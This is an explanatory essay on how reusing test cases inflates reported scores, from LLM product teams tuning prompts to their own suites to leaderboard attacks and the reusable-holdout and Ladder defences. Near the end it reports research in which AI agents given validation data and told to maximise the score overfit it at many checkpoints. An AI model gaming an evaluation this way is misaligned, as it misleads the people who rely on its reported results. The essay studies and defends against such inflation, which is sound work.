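# When developers grade their own tests and report perfect scores

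## What a perfect score on one's own tests can show

Companies that build products on large language models test them with evaluation suites, which are fixed collections of test cases with rules for grading the system's output on each one. Most of these companies don't train their own models. They pay for access to a frontier model, one of the most capable models from developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and shape its behaviour with written instructions (the prompt) and ordinary code around it. The people who write the prompt usually write the test cases too, and then report the share of cases that pass.

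Suppose a small deployer, meaning an organisation with few staff that builds a product on someone else's frontier model, makes a support assistant that answers customers' questions about bills, refunds and account settings. Two engineers collect 40 test cases, most of them from past complaints, and the assistant passes 26 on the first run. Over the next three weeks the engineers rewrite the prompt dozens of times, change how the assistant looks up help pages, and rerun the 40 cases after every change. By the end all 40 pass, and the company tells customers that the assistant scores 100% on its internal tests. This procedure is common, and much of it follows published advice. What can a customer infer from the 40 passes about next week's conversations?

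### Where the cases come from

Developers are usually advised to start with a small set of tests based on failures. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It advises teams to write down the checks they already run by hand, then turn user-reported failures from their bug tracker and support queue into test cases. The guide argues that a few dozen cases are enough early in development, when each change to the product has a large effect. This reasoning works for comparing versions, where a jump from 26 passes to 36 is easy to see, but not for estimating accuracy. With 40 cases, a score of 90% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, even if the test is perfectly fair.

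The invented company, with 40 cases and automatic grading, has a better test setup than most of its peers. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, surveyed 27 AI product companies from one start-up accelerator between December 2025 and January 2026. In 19 of them, developers tested the product as a side task. Nine relied on a small set of "golden samples" that someone inspected by hand, seven had no explicit criteria, and only three had a structured test set with automatic grading. Seventeen companies reported low confidence that a new version of their product was reliably better than the old one. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams at organisations ranging from start-ups to global enterprises. Fifteen worked without any curated set of tasks and expected outputs, and four of the other five had assembled theirs from existing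 test cases, logs and support tickets.

Interviews show in more detail how test cases and prompts grow together. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners for an hour each. Their products included banking chatbots and a summariser for call-centre conversations. Their test sets were often just lists of examples in a shared document. When a colleague or an early user hit an unexpected case, the developer would add a rule to the prompt and do a quick check. "For two months, all I did was tweak and tune prompts," one of them said. Another described sessions of an hour or two in which three developers tried about 100 queries and kept the prompt if the answers looked good.

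Five interviews are limited evidence, but van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, heard much the same from 19 practitioners in the first half of 2025. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks", and only three used a language model to grade outputs. Eleven were trying to make their ad-hoc tests repeatable, and most had not yet got as far as they wanted.

### Cases, graders and the two kinds of set

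A test case consists of an input, such as a customer's message, and a criterion for passing. A grader decides whether the case passes. The grader may be code that checks whether a refund appears in the database, a person who reads the answer, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted with a marking scheme. In the invented company, code grades 25 of the cases and an LLM judge grades the 15 in which tone or completeness matters.

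A development set contains the cases a team may look at and tune against, while a holdout is kept away from tuning and used only to estimate accuracy. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach evaluation to engineers and product managers, explain why the two are separated in hamel.dev's *AI Evals*. Every time a developer looks at development results and then changes the prompt or picks a model, information from those cases enters the system. After many rounds, the system may do well on the development set and poorly on new examples, even if none of the development cases ever appears in the prompt. Husain and Shankar are discussing how to tune an LLM judge, and they advise reserving 40 to 45% of the human-labelled examples for a single final test. Their argument also applies to the product that the judge grades.

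Adaptivity means choosing the next version of a system based on earlier results on the same test cases. Fresh cases are those that had no influence on the system. By these definitions, all 40 of the company's cases form a development set, and the company has no holdout.

Adapting a prompt to test results is not inherently bad. Lee and Kahng built a tool that deliberately tightens the loop between testing and revision. It generates difficult inputs, asks the developer why an answer was wrong, turns the reason into a new line of the prompt, and adds the failed example and several close relatives to the test set. In a study with 16 participants, people who used it wrote more detailed instructions and built larger test sets than people with a simpler tool. The tool also displays an accuracy figure for each version of the prompt. This figure helps a developer see whether an edit did harm, but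 a customer should not read it as a forecast of performance on new inputs, because it is measured on the same cases that shaped the prompt.

### An alarm or an estimate

One can read a score of 100% as the absence of a warning or as an estimate of how often the product works. Published advice supports the first reading.

The engineers at Anthropic distinguish suites by purpose. A regression suite holds cases that the system already passes, and the team reruns it to detect when a change breaks something. Its pass rate should therefore stay at nearly 100%. A capability suite measures improvement on cases that the system often fails, so its pass rate should start low. Once the system passes capability cases reliably, the team can move them into the regression suite. The engineers write in their guide that a suite at 100% gives "no signal for improvement".

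On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar warn against optimising for high pass rates. They say a team that passes all of its tests is probably not challenging its system enough, and that a 70% pass rate might indicate a more meaningful test. They also advise teams to retire tests that always pass or run them less often, starting with the expensive ones, whereas Anthropic's engineers would keep running the old cases continuously. This difference in emphasis comes from how much work the tests require. A check in code takes little enough work to keep for years, while an LLM judge needs over a hundred labelled examples and, by Husain and Shankar's account, weekly maintenance.

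The two pieces of advice are compatible on the main point because they serve different purposes. A team can use cases that the system passes to learn whether a change broke anything that used to work, but it needs failing cases to learn what to repair next. Cases selected because the system passes or fails them cannot show how often the product will fail a customer. The invented company could lower its score from 100% to 70% in an afternoon by adding 17 hard cases that the assistant gets wrong, without changing the prompt or any customer's experience.

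A perfect score is still decent evidence that 40 specific problems, some of which angered customers, have not come back. Having a test suite also makes it faster to adopt a new model. According to Anthropic, teams with suites can upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing.

### Zero failures in *n* cases

Suppose now that the 40 cases had been a fair test of accuracy. How much would 40 passes prove?

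Let *p* be the true failure rate, the share of real conversations that the assistant gets wrong. It passes one randomly chosen conversation with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent ones in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean sweep would happen just one time in twenty. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solving gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

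Any higher failure rate would make *n* straight passes even rarer. For comparison, the table also shows how often a system that fails 5% of the time would get a perfect score.

| Fresh cases, all passing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a perfect score if the true failure rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
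| 300 | 1.0% | below 0.001% |

For 40 cases the bound is 7.2%. If the assistant handles 1,000 conversations a week, 40 passes out of 40 are compatible with about 72 failures a week. The bound is close to 3/*n* for all the sizes in the table, so a company needs about 300 straight passes to claim a failure rate under 1%.

The formula behind these figures assumes that the test cases are a random draw from real use, that nobody tuned the system on them, and that the grading is correct. The company's suite meets none of these conditions.

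The suite's cases came from complaints. Engineers at Anthropic describe user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and warn that a suite can create false confidence if it does not match real usage. A customer who believes a wrong refund deadline has no reason to complain, so that kind of error never reaches the suite. The selection can also bias results the other way, because complaints tend to involve harder questions than the average conversation, and an untuned assistant would probably do worse on them than it does in use.

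The choice of test cases can also hide failures. If every refund case concerns a customer who deserves the money, an assistant that grants all refunds will pass. Anthropic faced a similar problem with web search in Claude.ai, where the team had to write both cases that call for a search and cases the model should answer from what it already knows.

The tuning is a bigger problem for the formula. Fourteen cases failed at the start, and the engineers kept changing the prompt until every case passed, so the suite would have ended at 100% for a wide range of true failure rates. For example, with one failure in 40 fresh cases, the upper bound is 11.3%. If an engineer then patches that case and reruns the suite, the bound seems to fall to 7.2%, but if the patch is a rule about one odd invoice, the assistant is no better on any other question.

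Grading errors can also change a score substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at Anthropic then found a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", along with ambiguous task descriptions and tasks with random results that no agent could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with less restrictive software around the model, it scored 95%.

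Those graders were too strict. In a suite that a team has tuned to 100%, the remaining grading errors are more likely to be lenient, because engineers investigate every failure and have little reason to check the passes. A lenient judge raises the bound on the failure rate. If it catches 80% of real failures and raises no false alarms, 40 passes on fresh cases limit the rate of failures it can detect to 7.2%, and therefore the rate of all failures to 9.0%.

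### Running the same case again

A language model's output varies between runs, so the same case can pass on one run and fail on the next. The engineers at Anthropic recommend running each case several times and distinguish two measures. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which suits a tool whose user can pick the best of several proposals. Pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, which suits a support assistant, whose customers expect the right answer every time. An assistant that passes a case 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing it three times in a row.

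A single perfect run can therefore hide unreliable cases. Suppose that each of the 40 cases has a 98% chance of passing on any one run. The whole suite then passes 45% of the time. An engineer who treats any failure as a fluke and reruns the suite has an 83% chance of getting a perfect result within three runs. If the company reports that result, it is reporting its best run, and each case still fails an average of once in every fifty runs.

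Running each case more times helps expose unstable cases. A case with a 75% pass rate has only a 6% chance of passing all ten of ten runs. However, repetition gives no information about questions outside the suite. Running forty cases ten times each produces 400 results, but the bound for 400 fresh cases does not apply to them.

Frontier models show this inconsistency even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in 136 families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but the same five averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model got every variant right on each of four runs. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot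 at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

A family passes only if all sixteen answers are correct. If each answer failed independently 3% of the time, only about 61% of families would pass, so the failures must cluster, with models getting most prompts right on every run and failing repeatedly on a few. This is encouraging for a product team, since repeated runs of a modest suite can find such unstable cases. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed at least once, so a random selection of easy questions would probably produce higher scores.

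### Four parts of the difference

Field accuracy is the share of real uses in which the deployed system does what it should. It is the number a customer cares about, and the number that a reported score seems to supply. The difference between the two has four parts:

**reported score − field accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + grading error + chance**

The adaptivity gap is the score on the reused cases minus the expected score on fresh cases from the same source. For the support assistant, the fresh cases would be complaints that the engineers had never seen. The distribution gap is the expected score on fresh cases from the suite's source minus the expected score on the inputs that users send. For the assistant, this is the difference between its expected score on fresh complaints and its expected score on all conversations. Grading error is the part of the score that comes from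 mistakes in the graders or reference answers. Chance covers which cases happened to enter the suite and how the model's output happened to vary on that run.

The numbers in this example are invented. The company reports 100%, but a careful reader of the transcripts finds that the LLM judge passed two bad answers. Correct grading would give 95%, so grading error accounts for 5 points. Over many repetitions with similar cases and new runs, the score would average 94%, so chance accounts for 1 point. On unseen complaints the assistant would get 82%, an adaptivity gap of 12 points. It gets 90% on ordinary conversations, which are easier than complaints, so the distribution gap is −8 points. The four parts add up to the 10 points between 100% and 90%.

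A part can be negative, as the distribution gap is here, so large errors can partly cancel out. A reported score close to field accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the team avoided overfitting. The company can't separate the parts with the 40 cases it has. It would need complaints that played no role in those three weeks, a random sample of ordinary conversations, and someone to reread the cases marked as passes.

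## Random guesses that climb a leaderboard

The adaptivity gap is easiest to see in data that contains nothing to learn. If the right answers are coin flips, every system has a true accuracy of 50%, and a higher score can only come from luck or from the way people used the test. Statisticians and computer scientists have used such data since the 1980s to measure how much reusing data can raise a score by itself.

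### Freedman's paradox

The statistician David Freedman published a well-known early version in 1983. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, treated one column as the outcome, and tried to predict it from the other 50 by linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of columns that best fits the outcome. Then, as analysts often do with a long list of variables, he kept only those with a p-value below 0.25 and refitted the regression on the same 100 rows. A p-value is the probability that noise alone would give a result at least as strong, so about a quarter of the useless variables pass this filter.

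Freedman ran the simulation 10 times, and Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, ran it 1,000 times. With all 50 variables, the test of the whole regression gave an average p-value of 0.50, as it should for noise. After the filter, the average was 0.011, below the customary threshold of 0.05. An analyst who looked only at the second regression would report a significant finding.

*R*², the share of the outcome's variation that the regression accounts for, fell from 0.50 to 0.31. *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) explains the high starting value. With *n* rows of noise and *p* fitted coefficients, the expected *R*² is (*p* − 1)/(*n* − 1), or about one half here. By this formula, a dozen noise variables picked in advance would reach only about 0.12. The dozen or so variables that passed the filter reach 0.31, and the significance test does not account for the 38 that the analyst discarded.

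Smaller tables have the same problem. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009) used a standard stepwise procedure to choose among 20 noise variables with 40 rows of data. The 95% confidence intervals for the chosen variables contained the true value only 41.9% of the time. The paper quotes Freedman's warning that uncritical use of standard methods produces "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

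Freedman's analyst sees all the data. In a machine learning competition, the organisers keep the test answers secret and return only a score for each submission. They calculate these scores on one part of the test set and rank them on a public leaderboard, then use the other part to decide the winner. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, showed that Freedman's procedure still produces misleadingly good results when the analyst sees only scores for the test data. They took 300 measurements from the brain scans of 628 people and shuffled the outcomes so that no measurement could predict them. Their simulated competitor submitted a separate model for each measurement, ranked the measurements by leaderboard score, and combined up to 30 of the best in one model. As the competitor added measurements, the error fell on the leaderboard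 but rose on the final test set.

### A majority vote of coin flips

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no data. The test has *n* yes/no cases, and the attacker sees only the score of each submission.

1. Write *k* lists of answers, choosing every answer by a coin flip.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Keep the lists that scored at least one half and discard the others.
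4. For each case, give the answer that most of the kept lists give.

A more efficient attacker reverses every answer in a low-scoring list instead of discarding it, so a list with 22 right answers out of 50 becomes one with 28. This version of the attack is also easier to analyse.

On a test with 50 cases, a random list gets 25 right on average, but most lists miss that number by a few. The number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 times as much, or about 5.6. After the attacker reverses the bad lists, each list therefore averages about 27.8 right and 22.2 wrong. For *n* cases, the share right exceeds the share wrong by about 0.8/√*n* on average.

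Now look at the votes on a single case, counting a right vote as +1 and a wrong vote as −1. Each vote averages 0.8/√*n* and has a standard deviation of almost 1. The lists are independent of each other, so the sum of *k* votes averages 0.8*k*/√*n* and has a standard deviation of about √*k*. The majority is right when the sum is positive. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives 0.8√(*k*/*n*), and the sum follows a bell curve closely enough that

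expected score of the vote ≈ Φ(0.8√(*k*/*n*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With 50 cases and 50 submissions this is Φ(0.8), or about 79%. On 50 fresh cases the same attacker would expect 50%, because none of the scores carried any information about them. The adaptivity gap is 29 percentage points.

The table compares the vote with a simpler strategy, which is to submit the same random lists and report the best one.

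| Random submissions on 50 cases | Expected score of the best single list | Expected score of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 64% |
| 50 | 66% | 79% |
| 100 | 68% | 87% |
| 200 | 69% | 94% |

Picking the best list soon brings little improvement, since each further point requires many more lists. The vote keeps improving because it combines a little information from every score. Blum and Hardt's attacker discards the bad lists, so has only half as many votes and reaches about 70% with 50 submissions.

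Blum and Hardt ran their version on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score, and averaged the results over five repetitions. They used the scoring method of Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, which at the time rounded scores to five decimal places. The vote's leaderboard error fell further below one half with more submissions, while its error on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half. By the formula above, adjusted for the discarded lists, 1,000 submissions would give a leaderboard accuracy of about 61%.

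Coarser rounding is a weak defence. With exact scores, an attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls, which would reveal all 50 answers of a small test in 50 submissions. Rounding to whole percentage points would stop this on a test of 4,000 cases, but it would not stop the vote. Blum and Hardt prove that the vote still works when each reported score is off by as much as 1/√*n*, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 cases.

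The size of the test matters much more, because the gain depends on the ratio of submissions to cases. An attacker needs 4,000 submissions to reach 79% on 4,000 cases. A product team with 40 or 50 cases can reach the same ratio in a few weeks of running its suite.

### Why the usual guarantee fails

A standard result seems to rule all of this out. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of *n* independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. For one system chosen before the test, the probability that its score differs from its true accuracy by more than *ε* is at most 2exp(−2*ε*²*n*). For *k* systems, adding up the *k* probabilities gives a limit on the chance that any of the scores is that far off. This step is the union bound:

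Pr(at least one score is off by more than *ε*) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2*ε*²*n*).

The bound's margin of error grows slowly as more systems are tested, because it depends on the logarithm of *k*, the number of systems. On 4,000 cases, one system's score is within 2.1 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. For 1,000 systems, all the scores are within 3.6 points with the same probability.

The attacker's 1,000 random lists stay within this bound, but the final vote exceeds it, scoring about 61%, which is 11 points above its true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a system chosen without regard to the test answers, and the attacker built the vote from scores that depend on those answers. Counting the vote as a 1,001st system doesn't help, because the attacker had not fixed it when the scoring began.

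To repair the bound, we can count every vote the attacker could have ended up with. A thousand decisions to keep or discard a list allow 2^1000 possible votes, and the random lists fix all of them before the first score arrives. With 2^1000 in place of *k*, the margin becomes about 30 points. The repaired bound is valid but useless for measuring a system's accuracy.

The same counting applies to a team that uses the score to decide whether to keep each prompt change. Hardt's *The reusable holdout* (2015) extends the warning from competitions to companies that test improvements on an internal benchmark before deploying them.

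Two theoretical results limit how far a better scoring method could prevent this damage. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, consider an algorithm that holds *n* samples and answers questions of the form "what share of the population has this property?". Such an algorithm can accurately answer exponentially many questions if the analyst fixes them in advance, but if each question may depend on earlier answers, no efficient algorithm can stay accurate for more than about *n*³ questions. Their proof constructs an analyst who recovers the hidden samples one by one, using roughly *n*² questions for each, until the algorithm has almost no unseen data left. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about *n*², which nearly matches what known algorithms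 achieve. Both results assume, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. When each sample has enough attributes, the limits hold even for algorithms with unlimited computing power. The limits concern the worst possible analyst, so they don't rule out methods that protect a test for a limited number of uses, or that answer a narrower question, as Blum and Hardt's Ladder does for leaderboards.

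### Baidu and the ImageNet server

Competition organisers usually limit the number of submissions instead. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an influential image-recognition contest, allowed two test submissions a week. In May 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu announced a record-low error rate of 4.58% on the challenge's images. The Register (2015) gives the rival figures as 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, so Baidu led Google by 22 images in every 10,000.

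On 19 May, ImageNet (2015) announced that an unnamed group had used multiple accounts to get around the weekly limit. A second notice, on 2 June, identified Baidu. According to ImageNet, the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 over five days in March. The limit of two a week would have allowed about 48 over the full period.

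The organisers said this could help a team in two ways. A team can submit many nearly identical systems and report the best, which they said gives "a small but potentially significant advantage". It can also use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further. The organisers told the Baidu team that its results were not directly comparable with those of others, and asked it to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months. The request covered every task because the tasks shared some data and the organisers were concerned about any new Baidu system that built on the earlier results. AFP brought the news to a wider public in *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015).

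Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for the mistake. He also argued, in a statement quoted in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, that the limit applied separately to each of the paper's five authors. That would have allowed the team about 240 submissions. Baidu rejected this defence in a letter to its staff, saying its own inquiry had found that Wu directed junior engineers to exceed the limit.

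Nobody showed that the extra submissions produced the lead. The organisers could not have told from the scores alone, because a real improvement of 0.22 points would look the same on the leaderboard as a lucky pick from 200 similar systems.

### Noise and real repairs

The voting attack is a worst case because the attacker's lists contain no knowledge, so every point gained is spurious. Most product teams do something quite different. When the engineers of the hypothetical support assistant correct a refund deadline that it has been getting wrong, the score rises because the product is better, and next week's customers get the right deadline too.

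Successive versions of a working product also differ much less than random lists do. Suppose 50 versions of a prompt all give the same answers on 45 of 50 cases and get each of the other five right or wrong at random. There is an 80% chance that the best version gets all five right, while an average version gets two or three. Choosing the best version inflates the score by about five points, compared with 29 for the vote of coin flips. Blum and Hardt add that analysts do little harm if they use a test only to check whether a new version is well above the previous best, because they are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

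However, an in-house suite is more exposed than a leaderboard in one respect. The attacker sees only scores, whereas the engineers can read every failing case and its expected answer. They do not need a vote, because they can reach 100% by adding a narrow rule for each failing case, like the patch for one odd invoice.

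## The reusable holdout and the Ladder: limiting what a test reveals

Submissions made of coin flips can climb a leaderboard because every exact score reveals a little about the hidden answers. In 2015 computer scientists published two methods for reusing a test set while limiting how much it reveals. Thresholdout protects a holdout that an analyst consults many times, and the Ladder protects a public leaderboard. Both put a program between the developers and the test cases that gives less than a full answer.

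### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, start from the usual split into a training set and a holdout. The analyst can do anything with the training set but can reach the holdout only through Thresholdout. Each question asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of cases that a classifier gets right. Whoever runs the program chooses a threshold *T* (0.01, for example), a noise level *σ* and a budget *B*. The program then works as follows:

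1. Add random noise to *T* to get a working threshold.
2. For each question, compute the average on the training set and the average on the holdout.
3. Check whether the two averages differ by more than the working threshold plus a fresh draw of noise.
4. If they don't, return the training average.
5. If they do, return the holdout average plus noise, take one off the budget, and draw a new working threshold.
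6. When the budget reaches zero, refuse all further questions.

When a result holds up, the analyst gets back the value already computed on the training set and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees. If the result overfits the training set, the analyst instead gets a corrected value with noise added, which uses up one unit of the budget.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, a property from research on protecting personal data. It means that the output barely depends on any one record. Formally, replacing a single record changes the probability of any given output by at most a factor of e^*ε*, where *ε* is a small number. Exact scores lack this property, because replacing one record can change the score with certainty.

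A privacy guarantee limits overfitting because it limits how much any one case in the holdout can affect the analyst's choice of classifier. If one case were replaced with a fresh case from the same source, the probabilities of the private answers would barely change, so the analyst would choose each classifier with almost the same probability. On average, the chosen classifier therefore can't do much better on the case that was in the holdout than on a case that wasn't. The same argument applies to every case, so the expected holdout score is at most e^*ε* times the expected true accuracy. With *ε* = 0.05, if the expected true accuracy were 80%, the expected holdout score would be at most about 84%.

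The guarantee also holds under repeated use, although it weakens. If an analyst asks several private questions in a row, each depending on earlier answers, the total *ε* is at most the sum of the individual values. Thresholdout therefore needs a budget. Its total *ε* is 2*B*/(*σn*) for a holdout of *n* cases, which grows with the number of corrections and shrinks with more data or more noise.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, until the budget runs out, all the answers are close to the truth with high probability. The number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and with roughly the square root of the budget. An analyst can therefore ask a number of questions exponential in *n*, as long as fewer than about *n*² of them overfit. This is compatible with the proofs that no efficient algorithm can answer more than about *n*² adaptive questions in general. Thresholdout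 relies mostly on the training set and uses up the holdout only when the training set's answer is misleading.

The paper's experiment resembles Freedman's. The training set and the holdout each have 10,000 cases, and every case has 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. The analyst keeps the attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is at least 0.01 in size. The analyst then predicts each label by a vote of up to 500 of these, chosen by their correlation in the training set. The true accuracy is 50%, but the ordinary holdout showed over 63%. The training set showed the same figure, so comparing the two did not reveal the error.

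A hand calculation nearly reproduces the 63%. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the filter by chance, and their average correlation with the holdout labels is about 1.5/√*n*. The formula for the vote of coin flips applies again, with 1.5 in place of 0.8 because the filter keeps only attributes with large chance correlations, and gives Φ(1.5√(500/10,000)) ≈ 63%.

With Thresholdout and a threshold of 0.04, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about four points. In a second experiment, Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real connection to the label. A classifier using exactly those 20 would be about 61% accurate. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the protection did not hide the real pattern.

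### Counting the possible histories

SparseValidate, a second algorithm in the same paper, needs no noise. The analyst may ask any yes/no question about the holdout, such as whether a classifier scores at least three points lower there than on the training data. The algorithm stops after a fixed number of questions or a fixed number of answers that signal overfitting.

The proof works by counting the sequences of answers the analyst could have received. If the answers so far total *k* bits, at most 2^*k* sequences are possible. Once the analyst's training data and way of choosing questions are fixed, each sequence leads to one next question. Someone could in principle list all these questions, at most 2^*k* of them, before opening the holdout. Because the list doesn't depend on the holdout, the union bound applies to it, with 2^*k* in place of the number of systems.

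Counting histories in this way gave a useless margin of about 30 points for the attacker who used 1,000 scores on 4,000 cases. SparseValidate makes most of those histories impossible. If at most five of 1,000 answers can signal overfitting, there are about 8 × 10¹² histories, or 43 bits instead of 1,000, which reduces the margin on 4,000 cases to about 6.5 points.

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, reverse this budget so that it limits how many hypotheses can pass. A scientist tests one hypothesis after another on a holdout, learns only whether each one passes, and stops after *k* have passed. If every test has a false-positive probability of at most *p*, the chance of accepting any false hypothesis in up to *s* attempts is at most *s*^*k* × *p*.

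With *k* = 1 this is *sp*, the same as for *s* hypotheses fixed in advance, so adapting to the answers doesn't increase it. Every hypothesis before the first pass has failed, so the scientist could have written the same list without the holdout, by assuming each time that the last one had failed. Nakkiran and Błasiok stress that the scientist must not see how well a hypothesis did, and suggest a separate small holdout for anyone who wants that number. They also propose that journals keep the holdout and run the tests themselves.

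### The Ladder

A leaderboard only has to be right about the best submission so far, which is less than a general holdout has to do. Blum and Hardt use this to get around the limit on adaptive questions. If a submission's error rate beats the displayed one by more than a margin *η*, their Ladder displays the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*. Otherwise the display doesn't change. With a margin of two percentage points and a displayed error of 20%, a submission with an error of 18.5% changes nothing, while one with an error of 15.7% changes the display to 16%.

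Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the display can change only about 1/*η* times. A history consists of the moments when it changed and the new values, and its length in bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. A smaller margin gives finer scores but allows more changes, which release more information. The best compromise for *k* submissions and *n* cases limits the error to the order of

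(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

With ordinary scores, the vote of coin flips produces an error of order √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with the number of submissions. No method can do better than order √(log(*k*)/*n*), even if competitors fix their submissions in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) narrowed the gap to this limit with a randomised version of the Ladder whose error falls as 1/*n*^0.4. It also showed that any further improvement would improve on the best known bounds for the general problem of answering adaptive questions.

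Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own margin using a statistical test. A submission has to beat the displayed error by the standard error of the difference between its results and those of the previous best. Under a voting attack adapted to the Ladder, the scores stayed about as accurate as expected for the same number of random lists fixed in advance. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own scores, which had shown little overfitting, so using it would have had little effect on honest competitors.

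### Attacks on the Ladder

An attacker can exploit the automatic margin. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, starts with a list that is half ones and half zeros, and swaps a single one with a single zero in each new submission. If both changes are right, the error falls by 2/*n*. The required margin is only about 1.4/*n*, because the two lists are almost identical and the standard error of their difference is therefore small. The attacker can thus gain two correct answers at a time. Correcting a single answer would have failed, because the improvement would have equaled the margin without exceeding it.

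A fixed margin prevents this but requires many cases. Zheng estimates that a leaderboard needs about 1,000 cases to be accurate to 0.1 and about a million to be accurate to 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The error also grows with the cube root of the number of accounts one competitor controls, since each account has its own history. By this estimate, using 30 accounts, as in the Baidu case, would roughly triple the error.

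Chaibub Neto and colleagues found a problem that matters more for small tests. Their attacker submits a separate model for each variable and keeps the variable that last improved the displayed score. The attacker then submits models that combine it with each of the others, and repeats the process. In a simulation with 1,000 useless variables and only about 40 leaderboard cases, ten rounds lowered the displayed error to around 0.4. The expected error on fresh data was about 1, the same as for a model that predicts nothing. The attack took nearly 10,000 submissions, far more than a contest would normally allow.

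Chaibub Neto and colleagues responded with LadderBoot, which hides when the score improves. It draws samples with replacement from the leaderboard cases, computes the error on each sample, and displays the average. With 100 or 1,000 samples, the average was still precise enough for the attacker to spot improvements, but with 10 they were hard to locate. An attacker could still submit the same model many times and average out the noise, so the researchers also recommend limiting submissions or rejecting near-copies. They thought the Ladder or LadderBoot might let an organiser raise the limit from, say, three submissions to 30 or 300, and planned to use them in the DREAM challenges, a series of biomedical competitions.

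### Competitions and automated research

*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that the public leaderboard with a separate final test is still the most widely used format. It also reports that by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, had given out about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks.

Interest in stricter methods has grown with AI agents that improve software or train models by themselves. Such an agent can go through hundreds of versions, and engineers can control exactly what it sees. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave agents based on Claude a form of the Ladder that returns one bit: whether the new model beats the best so far. On eight datasets covering tasks such as image classification and language modelling, these agents did as well as or better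 than agents that received the full score.

The short answers also make it possible to guarantee a margin of error. With 5,000 validation cases, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories. The margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. With only 50 validation cases, both margins would be ten times as wide.

The agents behaved differently when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on a separate holdout. Most product teams have the same kind of access to their own test cases, though they rarely have such instructions.

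In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that repeatedly proposes changes to a system. Their method, REUSE, reveals to the agent only whether each change was adopted. To decide, REUSE counts the cases where only the new version succeeds and those where only the old one does. If the new version is no better, it should win at most about half of these cases. REUSE divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all the comparisons that could arise from any sequence of decisions, so later changes need stronger evidence.

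In the experiments, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, using evaluation sets of 2,000 or 10,000 cases. Up to 20.7% of the changes adopted under other methods brought no real improvement, compared with 0% under REUSE. The final classifier under REUSE was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

### How many cases a small team would need

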